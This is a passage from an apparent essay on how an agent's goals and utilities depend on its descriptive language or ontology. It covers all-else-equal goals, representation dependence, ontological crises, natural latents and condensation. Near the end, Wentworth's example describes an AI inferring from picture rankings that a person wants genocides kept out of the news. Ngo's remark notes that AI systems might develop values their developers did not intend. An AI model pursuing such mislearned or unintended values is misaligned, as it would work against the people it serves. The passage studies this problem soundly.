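| Hot, rainy, windy: 2 | Cool, rainy, windy: 2.5 | Cool, dry, calm: 0.5 |
| Hot, rainy, calm: 1 | Cool, rainy, calm: 1.5 | Cool, dry, windy: 1.5 |
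| Hot, dry, windy: 1 | Cool, dry, windy: 1.5 | Cool, rainy, calm: 1.5 |
| Hot, dry, calm: 0 | Cool, dry, calm: 0.5 | Cool, rainy, windy: 2.5 |

In the everyday language, cooling always gains 0.5, so cool weather is a goal. In the Minnesotan language, cooling takes hot, rainy, windy weather from 2 down to 0.5 but takes hot, dry, calm weather from 0 up to 2.5, so neither cool nor hot is a goal. Priya's utilities are the same throughout. (The average gain is also the same, 0.5, because both languages pair the same four hot worlds with the same four cool ones.)

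In the Minnesotan language, cooling the weather can take both the rain and the wind from Priya, so her goal survives only if cool weather is worth at least 2 to her. Even the worst cool world is then as good as the best hot one. More generally, for any hot world and any cool world, we can invent a language in which they differ only in temperature. A goal therefore survives every such language only if other considerations can never outweigh it. For Priya, every cool world would have to be at least as good as every hot one, which is the crude reading that Doyle and colleagues rejected.

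A language can also create a goal by leaving out the comparisons that count against it. In Wellman and Doyle's example, someone likes wearing a raincoat when out in the rain and dislikes it otherwise. With "wearing a raincoat" and "out in the rain" as separate attributes, neither wearing a raincoat nor going without one is a goal. Suppose we replace "out in the rain" with two attributes, "wearing a raincoat and not out in the rain" and "not wearing a raincoat and not out in the rain". If either is true, we can't change whether the person is wearing a raincoat without changing that attribute too. The only comparisons left are between wearing and not wearing a raincoat in the rain, so wearing one becomes a goal. If we chose attributes that left only the comparisons out of the rain, going without a raincoat would become a goal instead.

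A goal carries over to another framing if outcomes that match in all the other attributes of the new framing also match in those of the original. Wellman and Doyle make a broader claim, that if a framing allows every combination of its attributes, any goal in it is a goal in all framings. The weather example shows that this is wrong, because both weather languages allow all eight combinations but cool weather is a goal in only one of them.

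In the logic of Doyle and colleagues, logically equivalent sentences within a single language always express the same desire. For a compound sentence, "all else" means the basic terms that have no bearing on whether the sentence is true. In the Minnesotan language, "rainy" is a compound of "hot" and "Minnesotan", so only "Arizonan" stays fixed. Hot, rainy, calm weather and cool, dry, windy weather are both not Arizonan, so the test compares them, and Priya values the first at 1 and the second at 1.5. Wanting rain therefore fails the test too, although rain always adds 1 to her utility.

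### When the language supplies the probabilities

An agent's choices can depend on its language even if its utilities don't, because the agent may have to fill in missing probabilities. Halpern and Koller, in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, consider an object we know nothing about. If the only basic term is "colorful", symmetry suggests a probability of 1/2 that the object is colorful. Suppose instead that the basic terms are "red", "blue" and "green", any of which can apply together, and that "colorful" means having at least one of them. Seven of the eight combinations are then colorful, so the same reasoning gives 7/8.

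Halpern and Koller ask whether any method of inference could avoid this. They call a method representation independent if it reaches matching conclusions under every translation that neither adds nor removes logical consequences. They prove that such a method, given only facts treated as certain, can conclude almost nothing beyond what those facts imply. For any proposition the facts leave open, it can only place the probability somewhere between 0 and 1.

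In the color example, suppose a method with no information gives "colorful" a probability of 0.3. We could have used "red" as the basic term instead, so the method must also give "red" 0.3, and likewise "blue" and "green". If an object can have only one color, the probability of "red, blue or green" is 0.9. But "red, blue or green" is a translation of "colorful", which has probability 0.3.

They also prove that no representation-independent method can assume by default that unrelated things are independent. The weather languages illustrate this. Suppose a forecast gives probabilities of 0.8 for hot weather, 0.68 for rain and 0.5 for wind, but no information about how they are connected.

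- If we treat "hot" and "rainy" as independent, hot rain has probability 0.8 × 0.68 = 0.544.
- If we treat "hot" and "Minnesotan" as independent, "Minnesotan" must have probability 0.8, because rain then gets 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Hot rain has probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

Priya's neighbor grows orchids, which are worth 1 outdoors in hot rain, 0 outdoors in any other weather, and 0.6 in a greenhouse whatever the weather. The neighbor should use the greenhouse on the first calculation and leave the orchids outside on the second. Priya's own expected utility is the same on both calculations, because she adds up separate scores for rain, wind and cool weather, and the forecast fixes the probability of each.

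The theorem applies to agents that have to work out their probabilities from a list of basic terms, so it doesn't show that values depend on language. An agent that already has probabilities and utilities for the worlds can translate both, and learning something new has the same effect in either language. The theorem also doesn't cover all-else-equal goals, which involve preferences and not probabilities. Even for the agents it covers, some changes of language are harmless. Spreading probability evenly over the worlds gives each kind of weather 1/8 in both languages, because both divide the possibilities equally finely. A language that split some worlds and not others would change the result, which is also a problem for measures of optimization that count outcomes.

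The result is also weaker for information about probabilities. A method that infers a probability of at least 1/3 from one of at least 1/4 is representation independent, though nobody would want to use it. Halpern and Koller claimed a stronger theorem in 1995 but withdrew it after Manfred Jaeger's work showed that a method of this kind was a counterexample.

Halpern and Koller still think some conclusions shouldn't depend on language. Suppose two agents have different sensors, and therefore different basic terms, but have observed nothing yet. It would be odd for them to disagree about how far away a tree is, and odder still for them to swap opinions when they swapped sensors. Halpern and Koller recommend choosing which translations shouldn't matter, such as replacing "colorful" with "red, blue or green", and building a method whose answers don't change under those translations. We could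 also require goals to stay the same under chosen translations, but we would need a reason to exclude translations into Minnesotan.

### Ranking the worlds directly

The surest way for a stated goal to pass the test is to state it as a ranking of whole worlds, without mentioning their features. Priya's eight utilities are the same in both languages, but they are simpler to describe in the everyday language, where we add up three separate scores. No three such scores work in the Minnesotan language, because cooling sometimes helps and sometimes hurts. There we need a rule something like this: in hot weather, we count 1 for Minnesotan and 1 for Arizonan, and in cool weather, we start from 0.5 and add 1 for each of the two that doesn't apply.

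Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, gives a reason not to worry if the scores for separate features change with the language. "It is rainy" can be true only as part of some complete world, so what matters in practice is the value of complete worlds. The scores for separate features are a way to keep track of that value.

It is also easy to add values incorrectly. Suppose the value of "X and Y" were always the value of X plus the value of Y. If Y is X, the value of X must equal twice itself, so everything is worth 0. Brown credits this result to Graham Oddie and blames double-counting, since "rainy" and "windy" both contain the weaker claim "rainy or windy". Brown's corrected rule adds the value of "rainy" to the value of "dry or windy", which have no content in common. With this rule, we can find scores to fit almost any ranking of worlds, so requiring values to add up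 does little to determine which ranking to have.

All this supports treating a goal as a ranking of worlds, but stating a goal that way is impractical. Twenty yes-or-no features produce 1,048,576 worlds, and a list of their utilities doesn't help with a world that isn't on it. If the values are separable in the chosen terms, twenty scores can replace the list. Ranking worlds directly is more realistic as a check. Someone who says "cool rather than hot" can look at a few pairs of complete worlds, such as "hot, rainy, windy" and "cool, dry, calm", and say which world in each pair they prefer.

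### Natural predicates

Most people feel that "rainy" is a better term than "Minnesotan". Nelson Goodman raised the same issue about prediction in 1955. Something is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. All the emeralds examined so far are both green and grue, but the two descriptions lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined later. As with the weather, we can define "green" in terms of "grue" and a partner term, so logic doesn't favor either.

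David Lewis argued in 1983 that some properties are more natural than others, and that sharing the more natural ones makes things objectively similar. He applied this to interpreting what people want. We should sooner attribute to someone a basic desire for long life than a desire for long life unless they were born on a Monday, and in that case for a life lasting an even number of weeks. On this view, the operator of the weather machine should keep the rain and wind, because "rainy" and "windy" pick out real similarities and "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan" don't.

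One difficulty is knowing which terms are natural. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers someone who has learned only that it is raining. In the everyday language, the theory "cool, rainy, windy" makes one fewer mistake than "cool, dry, windy", whatever the temperature and wind are. In the Minnesotan language, if the truth is hot, rainy and windy, "cool, rainy, windy" makes three mistakes and "cool, dry, windy" makes two. So evidence about the weather doesn't tell us which theory is closer to the truth until we know which terms to count.

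There could also be evidence about which terms are natural, for example if only natural properties take part in causal relations. We could then weight each language by the probability that its terms are the natural ones. An operator who is 90% sure that the everyday terms are natural would put cool, rainy, windy weather 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 steps away on average, and cool, dry, calm weather 2.8 steps away.

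Values raise a more basic problem. According to the philosopher David Armstrong, finding the genuine properties is a job for developed science, and our best guess would be the basic terms of fundamental physics. "Rainy" is unlikely to be among them, and "friend" and "cake" certainly won't be. Even if physics settled which similarities are real, it isn't clear why anyone's values should follow them.

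In ethics, terms built like "Minnesotan" can even be the better choice. Kant is often said to have held that happiness makes things better when the person is virtuous and worse when the person is vicious. Suppose the four cases have these values:

| | Happy | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 3 | 2 |
| Vicious | 0 | 1 |

When "virtuous" and "happy" are the basic terms, happiness isn't an all-else-equal goal. We can replace "happy" with "gets what they deserve", which is true of a person who is both virtuous and happy, or neither. This definition has the same form as that of "Minnesotan". In the new language, virtue always adds 2 and getting what one deserves always adds 1, so both are all-else-equal goals and their values can be summed.

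Schwarz, in *Is value additive?*, uses the same case to suggest how to choose terms. If swapping one feature for another sometimes makes things better and sometimes worse, we haven't yet found all the features that matter. Schwarz likes cycling and likes listening to music, but not both at once, because each makes it hard to focus on the other. So being able to focus also matters. By this standard, the right terms depend on the agent and not on nature. The everyday language suits Priya, and the Minnesotan language would suit someone who valued Minnesotan weather for its own sake.

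This seems a better guide for values than physics does, but we can't use it to work out an agent's ranking of worlds from the terms alone. We have to know how the agent ranks at least some worlds before we can see which terms suit it. Schwarz also accepts that if no simpler features work, we can count each complete possibility as a feature of its own, and we are then back to ranking worlds directly.

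### Making the language part of the goal

We could also accept that distances and all-else-equal goals are relative to a language. Pavel Tichý defended a strong version of this in 1978 by denying that the two languages describe the same worlds. In the everyday language, "hot, rainy, windy" is one step from "cool, rainy, windy". In the Minnesotan language, the supposed translations of these descriptions are three steps apart. If a possibility's identity depends partly on its neighbors, at least one of the translations must be wrong. The ranking then can't change between languages, because there is no shared set of worlds to rank.

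This has a serious drawback. Suppose two groups of forecasters, one for each language, have the same evidence and make what looks like the same forecast of cool, rainy, windy weather. If it turns out hot, rainy and windy, one group was close to the truth and the other was far from it, although both would have packed the same clothes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a "rather unpalatable incommensurability". The same would be true of values. If Priya had a friend who speaks Minnesotan and makes the same choices as she does in every kind of weather, we still couldn't say that they want the same thing.

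A milder version keeps the shared worlds and adds the missing information to the goal. Instead of "cool rather than hot, all else equal", Priya can say "cool rather than hot, with the same rain and wind". A Minnesotan speaker would have to translate "the same rain" as "the same answer to 'Is it hot if and only if it is Minnesotan?'" To keep that answer the same when the weather cools, whether it is Minnesotan has to change. Keeping the same wind changes whether it is Arizonan in the same way. So hot, rainy, windy weather becomes cool, rainy, windy weather in both languages, and Priya gains 0.5 in each.

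Wellman and Doyle suggest similar repairs for the raincoat goal. The person can restrict the goal to times when they're out in the rain, build the condition into the goal ("if I'm out in the rain, I'm wearing a raincoat"), or name the more basic aim of staying dry. These repairs require people to know what their goal depends on. Priya can list rain and wind because her example has only three features. Someone giving instructions about a whole city couldn't list everything that should stay the same, and would have to trust whoever followed the instructions to divide up the world in a similar way.

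### Two names for one thing

So far, whoever applied the test knew how the languages matched up, but the agent itself may not. In *Precis of The Objects of Credence*, Mahtani (2024) gives the example of Tom, who is confident that George Orwell is a writer but doubts that Eric Blair is one, not knowing that they are the same man. Mahtani argues that a degree of belief about a person or thing therefore always depends partly on how we pick that person or thing out. She extends the point to decision tables, where the states, outcomes and actions can all depend on the names we use.

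Suppose Tom would pay $100 for dinner with George Orwell and nothing for dinner with Eric Blair, which was Orwell's real name. On the usual view of names, the two dinners take place in the same worlds, so a utility function over worlds has to value them equally. Renaming something can change how much an agent values it unless the agent knows that both names refer to the same thing.

Mahtani considers two kinds of solution and finds difficulties with both. One keeps the possible worlds and reinterprets the names. For example, "George Orwell" might mean "the author of *Animal Farm*" and "Eric Blair" might mean "the man who lives next door". These are different people in some worlds, so Tom can value the dinners differently. The other adds impossible worlds, in which Orwell isn't Blair. Either way, we can check Tom by telling him that Orwell is Blair before writing down his utilities, much as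 we would check the patients choosing between surgery and radiation.

Names cause more trouble when a decision affects several people. Roughly, the ex ante Pareto principle is that we should choose one policy over another if it gives everyone prospects at least as good and someone better ones. Mahtani (2017) argues in *The ex ante pareto principle* that a person's prospects can depend on how we refer to that person. Suppose a hospital knows that one of its two patients, Ann or Bob, carries a certain gene, and each is equally likely to be the carrier. Treatment 1 gives the carrier a benefit of 10 and the other patient nothing. Treatment 2 gives each of them 4.

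| | Ann | Bob | The carrier | The non-carrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If we call the patients Ann and Bob, treatment 1 is better for both and the principle recommends it. But when we call the same two people, with the same possible outcomes, the carrier and the non-carrier, treatment 1 is worse for one of them and the principle recommends nothing.

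According to *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*, almost every choice of policy involves rival ways of naming the people it affects. Mahtani proposes a revision inspired by supervaluationism, which counts a claim as true only if it is true on every acceptable way of making it precise. If both ways of naming the patients are acceptable, treatment 1 no longer qualifies. *The Reflection Principle and the Ex-Ante Pareto Principle* (2024) objects to this use of supervaluation. The revision seems to make the principle much less useful, because most risky policies leave someone worse off, and "whoever ends up worse off" also refers to a person. To keep it useful, we would need a reason to prefer "Ann" and "Bob" to such descriptions, much as the operator of the weather machine needed a reason to prefer "rainy" to "Minnesotan".

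## Carrying values over to a new ontology

The rival languages so far have described the same worlds, so translating a list of utilities only meant renaming its entries. When an agent changes its ontology, its old and new languages no longer share a list of worlds. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc imagines an agent that understands the world through classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its utility function depends on the temperature, which depends on how atoms move. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined. Its predictions improve, but it no longer knows how much any of the predicted states is worth. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, which the agent has to resolve before it can plan. Demski raised the same problem against physical domains.

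An agent that values only its own observations never has this crisis, because its possible observations stay the same when its ontology changes. De Blanc rejects that solution because we usually care about what lies behind our observations, as the donor cared about the village well.

### Splitting possibilities and adding new ones

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, describe someone deciding whether to see tonight's film at a local cinema. The film will be in French or German, and it will be a thriller or a comedy, which makes four possibilities. The person then realizes that, because their French and German are poor, the difficulty of the dialogue matters too. This is a refinement, because it splits each possibility into an easy version and a hard one, for a total of eight. If the person had instead realized that the film might be a drama, that would have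 been an expansion, adding two possibilities to the original four. A single discovery can both refine and expand the set of possibilities.

Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, derive the two kinds of change from the things an agent can do and the consequences it can imagine. In their model, a state specifies the consequence of every available act, so two acts and two consequences give 2² = 4 states. Discovering a third consequence gives 3² = 9 states, the original four and five new ones. Discovering a third act instead gives 2³ = 8 states, because each old state splits in two, one for each consequence the new act could have. For example, syphilis was a new consequence of a familiar act when it reached Europe, while the nuclear chain reaction gave physicists a new way to produce familiar consequences, electricity and explosions.

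Under Karni and Vierø's axioms, the agent ranks lotteries over the old consequences as before, so it keeps its old utilities, apart from the choice of zero and unit. The old states also keep their relative probabilities. If three states had probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and newly discovered states take up 0.2 in total, the old ones shrink to 0.4, 0.24 and 0.16. If a new act splits the old states into finer ones, the total probabilities of the resulting groups keep the same ratios. Karni and Vierø call this "reverse Bayesianism", because an agent that learns in the ordinary way rules out some states and scales up the probabilities of the rest in the same proportional way.

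The theory doesn't determine how much probability the new states get, or what a new consequence is worth. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extend the theory to discoveries that also rule out some of the old states. Karni and Vierø (2014) extend it to agents that expect to make discoveries. Such an agent can assign a utility to consequences that it can't yet describe and that may not exist.

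Steele and Stefánsson deny that the ratios must always stay the same. Suppose you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when your partner was supposed to be working late. You conclude that they are having an affair and are not just warm friends. Someone then points out that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which hadn't occurred to you. An affair now seems less likely relative to friendship than it did before, and this change isn't irrational.

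Refinement can have the same effect. If the filmgoer thinks the cinema's owner is simple-minded, noticing that dialogue can be easy or hard makes a film with easy dialogue seem likely. If easy dialogue suggests a thriller, a thriller becomes more likely relative to a comedy. A defender of the rule could split this change into two steps, a growth in awareness that preserves the ratios and then an ordinary change of belief. Steele and Stefánsson reply that nothing would prompt the second step. They conclude that there is no general way to separate the beliefs that a growth in awareness affects from those it doesn't.

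Their objection is about probabilities, but Karni and Vierø's theory also has a gap in how it handles values. Karni and Vierø can keep the old utilities because the consequences in their model never split. A new act divides the states but leads to the same consequences as before. The theory covers a new source of electricity, but not the discovery that one of the old consequences was really two different things, as when Nora learns that her friend is a pair of twins.

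### What a split leaves open

Suppose an old world with utility 6 splits into two equally likely new worlds. Any pair of utilities (6 + t, 6 − t), such as (6, 6), (12, 0) or (0, 12), keeps the average at 6. The agent makes the same choices with any of these pairs, as long as every option keeps the two new worlds equally likely.

An option that shifts the balance toward one version has a different value under each pair. For example, making the first version certain is worth 6, 12 or 0, depending on the pair. An agent choosing between that option and another old world worth 8 should choose the first version if its utilities are (12, 0) and the other world otherwise. The agent's earlier choices can't show which pair is right if they never changed the balance between the two versions.

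If three old worlds each split in two, knowing the old direction leaves three numbers to choose, one for each split.

Picking (6, 6) amounts to a judgment that the difference doesn't matter, so it isn't a neutral answer. Sometimes the agent's other values settle the question. If Nora learns that one of her twins steals, for example, she doesn't need a theory of ontological change to value them differently. The hard cases are those where nothing she already cares about bears on the new distinction.

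The agent may not want to keep the average either. As with the homeowner's "job done", the filmgoer chose a single number for a thriller without considering the difference between easy and hard ones, and that number is right only for a particular mix of the two.

Expansion leaves even more open. The old utilities of thrillers and comedies place no limit on what a drama is worth.

### De Blanc's maps between models

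De Blanc proposes using the structure of the two ontologies to translate the utility function. The method applies to finite state models, which have a finite number of hidden states that the agent doesn't observe directly. At each step, the agent takes an action. The model then moves to a state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state, and that state produces an observation. The old and new models may have different states, but they have the same actions and observations.

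For each action x, a matrix Tˣ contains the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state. Another matrix, A, contains the probability of each observation in each state. We mark the old model with 0 and the new one with 1.

The translation uses a map φ, which assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states. If φ sends a new state to old states worth 0 and 1 with equal probability, the new state is worth 0.5. In general:

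U₁(new state) = the sum, over old states, of φ(old state given new state) × U₀(old state)

De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the models, and not on how anyone labels the states. If the two models have the same structure, φ should match their states exactly, and if they are nearly the same, it should nearly do so. To find it, de Blanc adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones. Despite the notation, it doesn't have to be a true inverse. The two maps should let each model simulate the other:

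1. Start in a state of the new model and use φ to translate it into the old model.
2. Apply an action in the old model.
3. Use φ⁻¹ to translate the result back.
4. Compare this with what the new model predicts directly.

The same comparison runs in the other direction, and each model should also predict the other's observations. The best pair of maps minimizes

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

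where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one distribution approximates another, added up over the starting states. It is 0 for a perfect match. If the true result is certain, it equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the approximation gives to that result. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each observation term, which doesn't fit the sizes of the matrices. The version here follows the paper's description in words.)

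In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it sees whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Standing at the right end is worth 1 to the agent, and standing in any other cell is worth 0. The agent then learns that the corridor has five cells.

De Blanc searched for the maps by hill climbing, which makes small changes and keeps the ones that help. Different random starts led to different local optima, and de Blanc reports the best result of ten runs. The last column of the table shows what would happen to a different goal, which is to stand in the third of the four old cells.

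| New cell | Old cell under φ | Utility, goal "right end" | Utility, goal "old cell 3" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The translated goal is to stand at the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. De Blanc thinks one could just about defend standing one step short of the end, since the corridor is longer than the agent believed, but he finds any other answer counterintuitive.

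In the other direction, φ⁻¹ sends each end to the matching end. It sends old cell 2 mostly to new cell 2 (0.715) and new cell 3 (0.270), and old cell 3 mostly to new cell 4 (0.715) and new cell 3 (0.283). To check one of the simulations, suppose the agent moves right from new cell 2, which takes it to new cell 3. The simulation translates new cell 2 into old cell 2, moves right to old cell 3, and translates back, which gives new cell 3 a probability of only 0.283. This adds −ln 0.283, or about 1.26, to the total. Moving right from new cell 4 adds nothing, because the simulation correctly arrives at the right end.

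De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other ontology and back nearly recovers the original. This holds for old cells 2 and 3, which return to themselves with probabilities of about 0.85 and 0.86. It holds less well for the new cells, because the four old cells can't preserve all the distinctions between the five new ones, and the middle new cell returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276.

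The method also addresses the problem of splits. Every translated utility is a weighted average of old ones, so no new state can be better than the best old state or worse than the worst. If an old world worth 6 splits into two that look and behave alike, φ can map both to the old world, which gives (6, 6). The method could give (12, 0) only if the new worlds resembled old ones worth 12 and 0.

Relying on structure also creates a problem when the agent values a difference that doesn't affect its observations. For example, the donor wants a real village well, not a perfect fraud. If the two produce the same reports and respond identically to everything the donor does, swapping them doesn't change de Blanc's quantity. The search could then return a map that gives the fraud the value of the real well.

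De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and offers it as a way to start the discussion. The method covers only finite state models, and the search isn't feasible for large ones. De Blanc leaves open what to do when the agent's sensors or motors change, when the two models divide time into steps of different lengths, and when states are continuous. The method also treats the agent's uncertainty about which model is correct separately from its uncertainty about the state within a model. Alternatively, the agent could use a single model in which only some states have utilities, and it would have to extend those utilities to the rest.

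### Valuing hidden variables

De Blanc translates whole states, but people mostly value particular things, such as friends, trees and the happiness of strangers. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) points out that these are latent variables, meaning parts of a person's model that are inferred and never observed directly. We infer that there is a tree from the light that reaches our eyes, but we care about the tree itself, not our estimate of it. Wentworth asks what such a variable corresponds to in the world, or in someone else's model.

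In Wentworth's main example, an AI tries to learn what a person wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that rarely makes the news. The person doesn't notice it in the pictures and ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. When the pictures include news reports of mass graves, the person ranks the world low. The AI may conclude that the person wants to keep genocides out of the news.

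Asking the person to rank the AI's actions instead of pictures doesn't solve the problem. The person can't work out all the effects of an action, and may predict them badly. Some actions may not fit the person's model, just as genetic engineering wouldn't have fit a premodern thinker's model. Watching what the person does also misses some values, because people can care about the happiness of strangers whom their choices will never affect.

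All these examples assume that the thing the person values exists. But suppose an AI is trying to help someone who values the happiness of ghosts. If it adopts the person's model of the world, it will make bad predictions, but a better model contains no ghosts, so part of the person's utility function has no input. Wentworth considers this the main conceptual obstacle to getting AI systems to do what people want, and thinks the difficulty lies more in the "pointers" from models to the world than in the values.

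Some variables seem to carry over. Trees, for example, are a pattern that occurs in many places, and examining one tree helps predict what others are like. Wentworth argues that even an alien with a very different model could recognize this pattern, because its predictive power doesn't depend on anyone's model. This suggests looking for properties that make a variable translatable.

### Natural latents

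In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a theorem about when one agent can be sure that its concept has a counterpart in another agent's model. The two agents must agree on how to pick out two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and must make the same predictions about them. Each agent may have different latent variables, but those variables must mediate between X₁ and X₂, which means that once we know the value of the latent variable, learning about X₁ gives us no more information about X₂.

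A latent variable is "natural" if it also meets a redundancy condition, which requires that its value can be determined from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone. By the theorem, the first agent can guarantee that its latent variable is a function of any permitted variable the other agent might use if and only if the first agent's variable is natural.

Nora's twins, Ada and Bea, are an example. Ada has a low voice and is left-handed, and Bea has a high voice and is right-handed. X₁ is what Nora hears at the door, a voice and perhaps an umbrella being shaken. X₂ is what she sees at the table, including which hand holds the cup and whether any sugar goes in. The umbrella and the sugar are independent of each other and of which twin has come. "Which twin it is" is then a natural latent, because it accounts for the connection between voice and hand, and either one identifies the twin.

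Nora's mother makes the same predictions but thinks in terms of three types of visitor: low-voiced with an umbrella, low-voiced without one, and high-voiced. Her types explain the connection equally well, and each type determines which twin is visiting. If Nora values a visit from Ada at 5 and one from Bea at 2, the three types are worth 5, 5 and 2. But if the mother cares about umbrellas, her values can't be translated into Nora's variable, because nothing at the table shows whether the visitor brought one.

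To see why a natural latent always translates, suppose that one of the mother's types could be either twin. Within that type, the voice at the door would still vary, and the hand at the table would always match it. The type would therefore leave the connection between voice and hand unexplained, which mediation rules out.

Only natural latents have this guarantee. The mother could have used everything she heard at the door as her latent variable, which satisfies mediation trivially because X₁ is fixed once that variable is known. Nora's concept is a function of that variable only if the sounds at the door determine the concept. The mother could also have used everything at the table, so that must determine Nora's concept too. These two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

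If both agents use natural latents, each can translate the other's variable, so the two variables are the same up to relabeling. The theorem also allows for small errors. In one of the paper's calculations, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether most flips were heads, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias explains any connection between the two batches, which almost always have the same majority unless the coin is nearly fair. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, knowing one batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority in the other, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most twice this uncertainty about the majority, or about 0.12 bits.

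Temperature is probably the best example for changes in physics. In a gas at equilibrium, one can determine the temperature from any reasonably large portion, and distant portions are almost independent given the temperature. Temperature should therefore be roughly a natural latent. De Blanc's agent might then be able to recover its goal in quantum terms, provided the new theory makes the same predictions about those portions of gas and explains how they are connected.

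That proviso excludes many ontological crises, because agents often change their ontology when its predictions fail. In the corridor, an agent that starts at the left end and moves right three times expects to see the right end under the old model and neither end under the new one. The theorem doesn't apply to these observations, though de Blanc's method gives a sensible answer here. Two theories can still make the same predictions about another part of the world, as relativity and Newtonian physics nearly do at low speeds. The theorem can then apply to concepts that are natural over that part.

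Natural latents may also fail to exist. An exact one exists only if some feature of X₁ always equals some feature of X₂ and the two parts are independent once we know that feature. Suppose Nora observes whether her friend is cheerful at the door and again at the table. The two observations agree 90% of the time, but every combination can occur, so no informative feature of one always equals a feature of the other. Since the observations are not independent, there is no exact natural latent. Nora could use the mood at the door as her latent variable, and her mother could use the mood at the table. Both choices satisfy mediation, but if the friend is cheerful half the time, knowing one mood leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the other.

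The theorem guarantees a translation for certain concepts, but it doesn't show that an agent's values consist of those concepts. Even where a natural latent exists, the agent may care about something else. If the twins were alike in every way that Nora could observe, "which twin it is" would fail the redundancy condition, but she might still want to see a particular one. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two agents have to work out which of their words refer to natural latents, and over which parts of the world.

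### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable that every part of the data reveals. Most of our concepts are more local, and they build on one another. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, covers whole systems of latent variables. In *Condensation*, Demski (2025) explains it by imagining an information desk where visitors ask one or more questions at a time. The clerks keep notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer, and for each visitor they must fetch every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to organize the notebooks so that clerks carry as little text as possible.

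Suppose a question about fluids and a question about animal populations each take ten pages to answer, and four pages of mathematics are the same in both answers.

| Arrangement | Pages fetched for one question | Pages fetched for both |
|---|---|---|
| A notebook for each question | 10 | 20 |
| One notebook with everything | 16 | 16 |
| A shared notebook of 4 pages and two of 6 | 10 | 16 |

The last arrangement is at least as good as the others in every case, and it can't be improved. It also separates out the mathematics as its own concept. In Eisenstat's theory, the questions are random variables, the notebooks are latent variables, and the amount of information in each notebook replaces its page count. A condensation is perfect if, for every set of questions, the clerks fetch exactly as much information as the answers contain. Eisenstat proves that two nearly perfect condensations of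 the same questions must have approximately matching concepts. We can turn a natural latent into a condensation by putting it in a notebook tagged with every question and putting everything else in separate notebooks. The agreement between natural latents is therefore a special case of Eisenstat's result.

As with natural latents, the required structure may not exist. Suppose the three questions are how one fair coin landed, how another landed, and whether the two match. Each answer contains one bit of information, and no two answers have any information in common. The clerks therefore have nothing to put in a shared notebook and must fetch three bits to answer all three questions. But the three answers contain only two bits in total, because any two of them determine the third, so no perfect condensation exists.

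Demski adds that the theory leaves out the computation needed to get an answer from the notebooks, and that its rule for fetching them is artificial. The more serious limitation for an agent in an ontological crisis is that the theorem compares condensations of the same questions. Demski interprets these as the questions that interest the agent, and someone who has stopped believing in ghosts no longer asks how the ghosts are doing. The theorem would have to be applied to questions that the agent asks both before and after the change.

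### Continuing to evaluate in the old ontology

An agent could keep its values unchanged, without translating its utility function, by using its old model for evaluation and the new one only for predictions. This works well when the old categories still sort the world correctly, as they do for the householder who keeps burning the same fuel after giving up the theory of phlogiston. It also amounts to choosing (6, 6) for every split, because distinctions that the old model can't express can't affect the evaluation.

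The old model fails when the agent observes something that the model rules out. Suppose the agent in the corridor starts at the left end and moves right three times. Its old model gives probability 1 to being at the right end, but the agent sees that it is at neither end. The usual rule for updating beliefs divides by the probability of the observation, which here is zero, so the agent can't use the old model to work out where it is or how good its situation is. If the agent couldn't see, it would stop in the fourth of five cells and count its goal as achieved.

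To prevent this, the agent would need a rule for describing new situations in the old terms, which is a map like de Blanc's φ. Kosoy suggests defining utility over large-scale things such as people and changing only the theory beneath them. This requires something similar, because the new theory has to imply which arrangements of particles are people. That may be fairly easy for ordinary people and much harder for borderline cases that the old terms never had to cover.

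It also doesn't help someone whose values depend on a false belief. A person who leaves food out every night to keep the ghosts happy, and then stops believing in ghosts, would go on leaving it out because the old ontology would still count this as doing good. Most people in that position would say they no longer had a reason to do it.

### Revising values as concepts improve

The person who fed the ghosts might instead reconsider what their concern for ghosts was about. Richard Ngo calls it "value systematization" when an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. For example, a utilitarian may start with separate objections to theft, cruelty and broken promises and come to see all of them as objections to making people worse off.

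This lets the agent evaluate possibilities that its old values didn't cover, much as a scientific theory extends old observations to new cases. It also seems closer to what people do than searching for a map between models. Ngo is interested partly in AI systems, which might in this way develop coherent values that their developers didn't intend.

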